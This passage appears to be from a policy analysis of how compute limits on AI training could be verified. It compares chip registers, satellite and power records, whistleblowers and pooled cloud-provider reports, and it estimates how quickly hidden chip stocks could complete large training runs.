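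The proposals they compare would regulate clusters far too small for this method, in one case anything above 16 H100s. Even much larger sites are missing from public lists. Epoch AI told 404 Media that many sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of AI compute (*Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*). Epoch's catalogue, which was meant to conly cover the largest sites, contained 15% of the world's AI chips when Koopmanschap and Barten used it.

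Electricity records can help find data centres down to about the same size as satellite images can. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough for an inspectorate to check individually. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of other businesses use as much power as the smallest of them.

Informants can reveal a covert training site of any size. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalties. Three people who reported the bank Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. The paper also suggests interviewing employees regularly, in case they can't safely contact inspectors themselves.

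Nobody knows how often insiders would report a secret AI training site. Suppose each person who knows about a site has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 100 people, the chance of at least one report is 63% a year, but with 20 it is 18%. A state that picks loyal staff would lower both figures.

The table shows how often a verifier could repeat each method. The readiness ratings draw on the 2026 reviews by Ansari, Avellar and Grunewald, and Koopmanschap and Barten, except those for whistleblowers and interviews, which come from Baker and colleagues. The reviews rarely specify a schedule, so most intervals are rough estimates of what is practical.

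| Method | Repeat interval | What it can detect | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and stock counts | Entries at each sale; full counts once or twice a year | Chips missing from declared sites | Needs engineering but no new research |
| Customs data | Monthly | Shipments that only one country records | Usable now |
| Location checks | Many times a day, while chips are online | Registered chips that have moved | Early prototype |
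| On-site inspection | Every few months, or after an alarm | Missing or extra chips at known sites | In use |
| Video inspection | Continuous with fixed cameras; monthly for guided tours | The same, less reliably | Needs some adaptation |
| Satellite images | Every few days or weeks | Unknown sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents | In use |
| Power records | Every second from a meter; monthly from bills | Unexplained work at known sites; large steady loads elsewhere | Usable now for rough checks |
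| Cloud-provider records | Continuous inside the company; twice a year to a regulator | Large customers, and divided runs if providers pool records | Records exist; pooling is at an early stage |
| Whistleblowers | Any time, but not on demand | Any violation that insiders know about | Ready; success rate unknown |
| Staff interviews | Every few months | The same | Ready; success rate unknown |

Repeating a method at short intervals is less useful for finding covert training than for checking declared chips. If an analyst can't recognise a site in one satellite image, they probably won't recognise it in the next. A verifier gains more by adding a different kind of evidence, such as sales records or interviews.

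### Runs divided among cloud providers

A developer that rents its chips can divide a training run among several cloud providers. Suppose five providers each host a fifth of a run of 10^26 FLOP. Each provider's records show 2 × 10^25 FLOP, below the threshold in the American state laws, and only someone who adds the five figures together can see that the run reached it.

Providers already hold much of the necessary information. They record how many chips a customer uses, for how long and with what network connections, for billing and maintenance. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, conclude that providers could probably use such data to recognise large training runs and estimate their compute without reading the customer's code. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that providers share information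 to identify customers who spread their purchases across providers.

In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) describe how pooling providers' reports could detect divided training runs. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, that each knows who its customers are, and that all of them report large jobs to one another or to a central body, using codes instead of customers' names. They think the main obstacle is political, because the US, the EU and China would have to coordinate.

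Pooling is meant to make secret training take three years or more, compared with about 100 days for a typical frontier run, rather than to make it impossible. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs will be 125 times as large after three years, so the secret model will be far behind. That delay is enough to stop a cheat from winning a race, but it is less useful under an agreement that limits everyone to the same size of model, because a model finished after three years would still break the limit.

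Pooling also depends on each provider recognising training on its own chips. Rahman and Tajdari warn that this defence fails if customers can disguise training as other work. Their classifier missed more than half of the training in its hardest test.

How often providers report also matters. Avellar and Grunewald would have providers report each customer's total compute twice a year. A run on 100,000 rented H100s that began just after one report would end five months before the next. With weekly pooling, the regulator would see about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP after the first week and could ask questions while three-quarters of the run remained. Ansari describes a proposal in which each provider counts a customer's chip-hours and raises a warning at set fractions of the threshold. A pooled count could trigger warnings in the same way.

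MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a combination of methods makes it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep a secret distributed training run going during a pause. MIRI is campaigning for an agreement to pause, and nobody has tested the combination against a real attempt.

### How soon a hidden stock must be found

If a share h of the world's S H100-equivalents is unregistered, and one developer controls all of it, a run of H FLOP at 40% utilisation takes:

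days = H ÷ (h × S × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400)

If S is 20 million, the world's stock of chips at the end of 2025, then 1% of that stock would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 14 days.

The best estimate of an actual untracked stock is Epoch AI's median figure for chips smuggled into China, 660,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. The range given earlier, 290,000 to 1.6 million, is wide mainly because Epoch AI doesn't know whether investigators have discovered 10% of the smuggling or 80%. The US think tank CNAS (2025) got a lower figure by counting online offers. It found 132 listings on Chinese marketplaces, which implied that about 100,000 H100s were for sale in December 2024. CNAS considered these data unreliable, and they would not include chips already sold.

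| Hidden stock (H100-equivalents) | Share of world stock | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 29 days | 289 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 2.9 days | 29 days | 145 days |
| 290,000 (low estimate for China) | 1.5% | 1 day | 10 days | 50 days |
| 660,000 (best estimate) | 3.3% | 11 hours | 4.4 days | 22 days |
| 1.6 million (high estimate) | 8% | 4 hours | 1.8 days | 9 days |

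The last three rows overstate the danger, because smugglers sell to many buyers, often in small lots. A developer with a tenth of the chips in the best estimate would need 44 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. The alleged Super Micro scheme, the largest single case, involved about 141,000 H100-equivalents. If one developer had received them all, which the prosecutors don't allege, it could reach the same total in 21 days. Many of these chips are also hidden only from the United States. The Chinese government may know where they are and could declare them under a treaty.

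A verifier who waits for the hidden run to start therefore has between a few days and a few months to find it. But evidence appears much earlier, because the developer first has to obtain the chips, put up or convert a building, connect the power and hire staff. If these preparations take a year and the verifier searches every quarter, with a 50% chance of finding the site each time, the chance of finding it before training starts is 94%. This assumes the four searches are independent, so each would have to use different evidence.

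A site that exists before an agreement begins gives no such warning, and its owner could finish a training run in the first week. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors track every new chip from the factory, they need to search for hidden capacity only when the agreement starts. The most important search is therefore a single thorough one, ideally before the limits take effect. Later searches are for finding anything it missed.

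Chips that this search misses also become more dangerous over time. Suppose 10,000 hidden chips would take 289 days to train a 10^26 FLOP model at the start of the agreement. If better algorithms double the effect of compute every nine months, as assumed earlier, the same chips could train an equally capable model in 18 days three years later.

### Whether closer monitoring drives training into hiding

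One objection to frequent monitoring of declared chips is that it teaches violators to use other chips. Whether it does depends on the costs. Let p be the chance of being caught on declared chips, q the chance of being caught at a hidden site, L the penalty and C the extra cost of hiding. A violator who cares only about the average result prefers the hidden site if:

(p − q) × L > C

More frequent monitoring raises p, which makes hiding more attractive. But C is large for anyone who has to buy the chips. The Super Micro servers were worth $2.5 billion, or about $17,700 per H100-equivalent, and smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the normal price. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would therefore cost $2.7–3.5 billion, excluding buildings and power. Renting enough declared chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, at the rate assumed earlier. The hidden cluster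 could be reused, but few companies could justify building one for a single model.

With p at 95%, q at 50% and C at $2.7 billion, hiding pays only if the penalty is worth more than $6 billion. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far below that. A company facing such a small fine might break the rule openly, but it wouldn't build a secret data centre to avoid it. The objection is stronger for states, which may already own the chips and could face sanctions or worse.

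Smuggling offers some evidence that restrictions push activity out of sight. Epoch AI estimates that the compute smuggled into China rose from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because the US tightened its export rules. Black-market demand seemed to fall when the US relaxed one of those rules. But the rules banned sales, which gives buyers a much stronger reason to cheat than more frequent inspections of chips they may lawfully use.

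Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem in Iraq in the late 1980s. Avellar and Grunewald say the IAEA's focus on declared facilities contributed to its failure to detect the country's secret weapons programme. The agency later began to consider much more information about each state. The case illustrates that a good record at declared sites doesn't rule out a secret programme elsewhere. It doesn't establish that inspections drove the programme into hiding, since Iraq had strong reasons to conceal it anyway.

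The reply that hiding is slow and costly is therefore convincing for companies but only partly convincing for states. Forcing a violator to hide still has some value, even when the violator is a state, because it slows training. A run that would take two days on 1.5 million declared chips takes 289 days on 10,000 hidden ones.

### Frequency or coverage

A violator who can choose where to train will train where the chance of being caught is lower. Suppose that chance is 90% on declared chips and 50% at a hidden site, and hiding costs little. Doubling the number of chip inspections raises the chance on declared chips to 99%, but the violator uses the hidden site and still faces a 50% chance. Adding an independent search method with only a 20% chance of success raises the chance at the hidden site to 60%, so the search is the better use of money. If the chance on declared chips were 20% instead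 of 90%, more inspections would be the better use until that chance reached 50%.

A domestic regulator should start with the known sites, because companies rarely gain from hiding training and none of the laws described earlier requires anyone to count chips or read their logs. Even a yearly comparison of recorded work with available chip-hours would cover computing that nobody outside the companies now checks. More frequent checks are worthwhile mainly at the largest sites, and only if the regulator wants to interrupt runs that last a few days.

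Once rival states have a basic inspection programme, coverage matters more. The cheapest way to extend it is to register chips as they leave the factory. If the world's stock of computing power keeps growing 2.6 times a year, a register that began today would cover 62% of it within a year and 85% within two, without anyone having to find old chips.

Waiting makes the search harder. If 3.3% of the chips sold in 2026 also disappear, they will add about a million H100-equivalents to the 660,000 already missing. The combined stock could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 1.7 days instead of 4.4.
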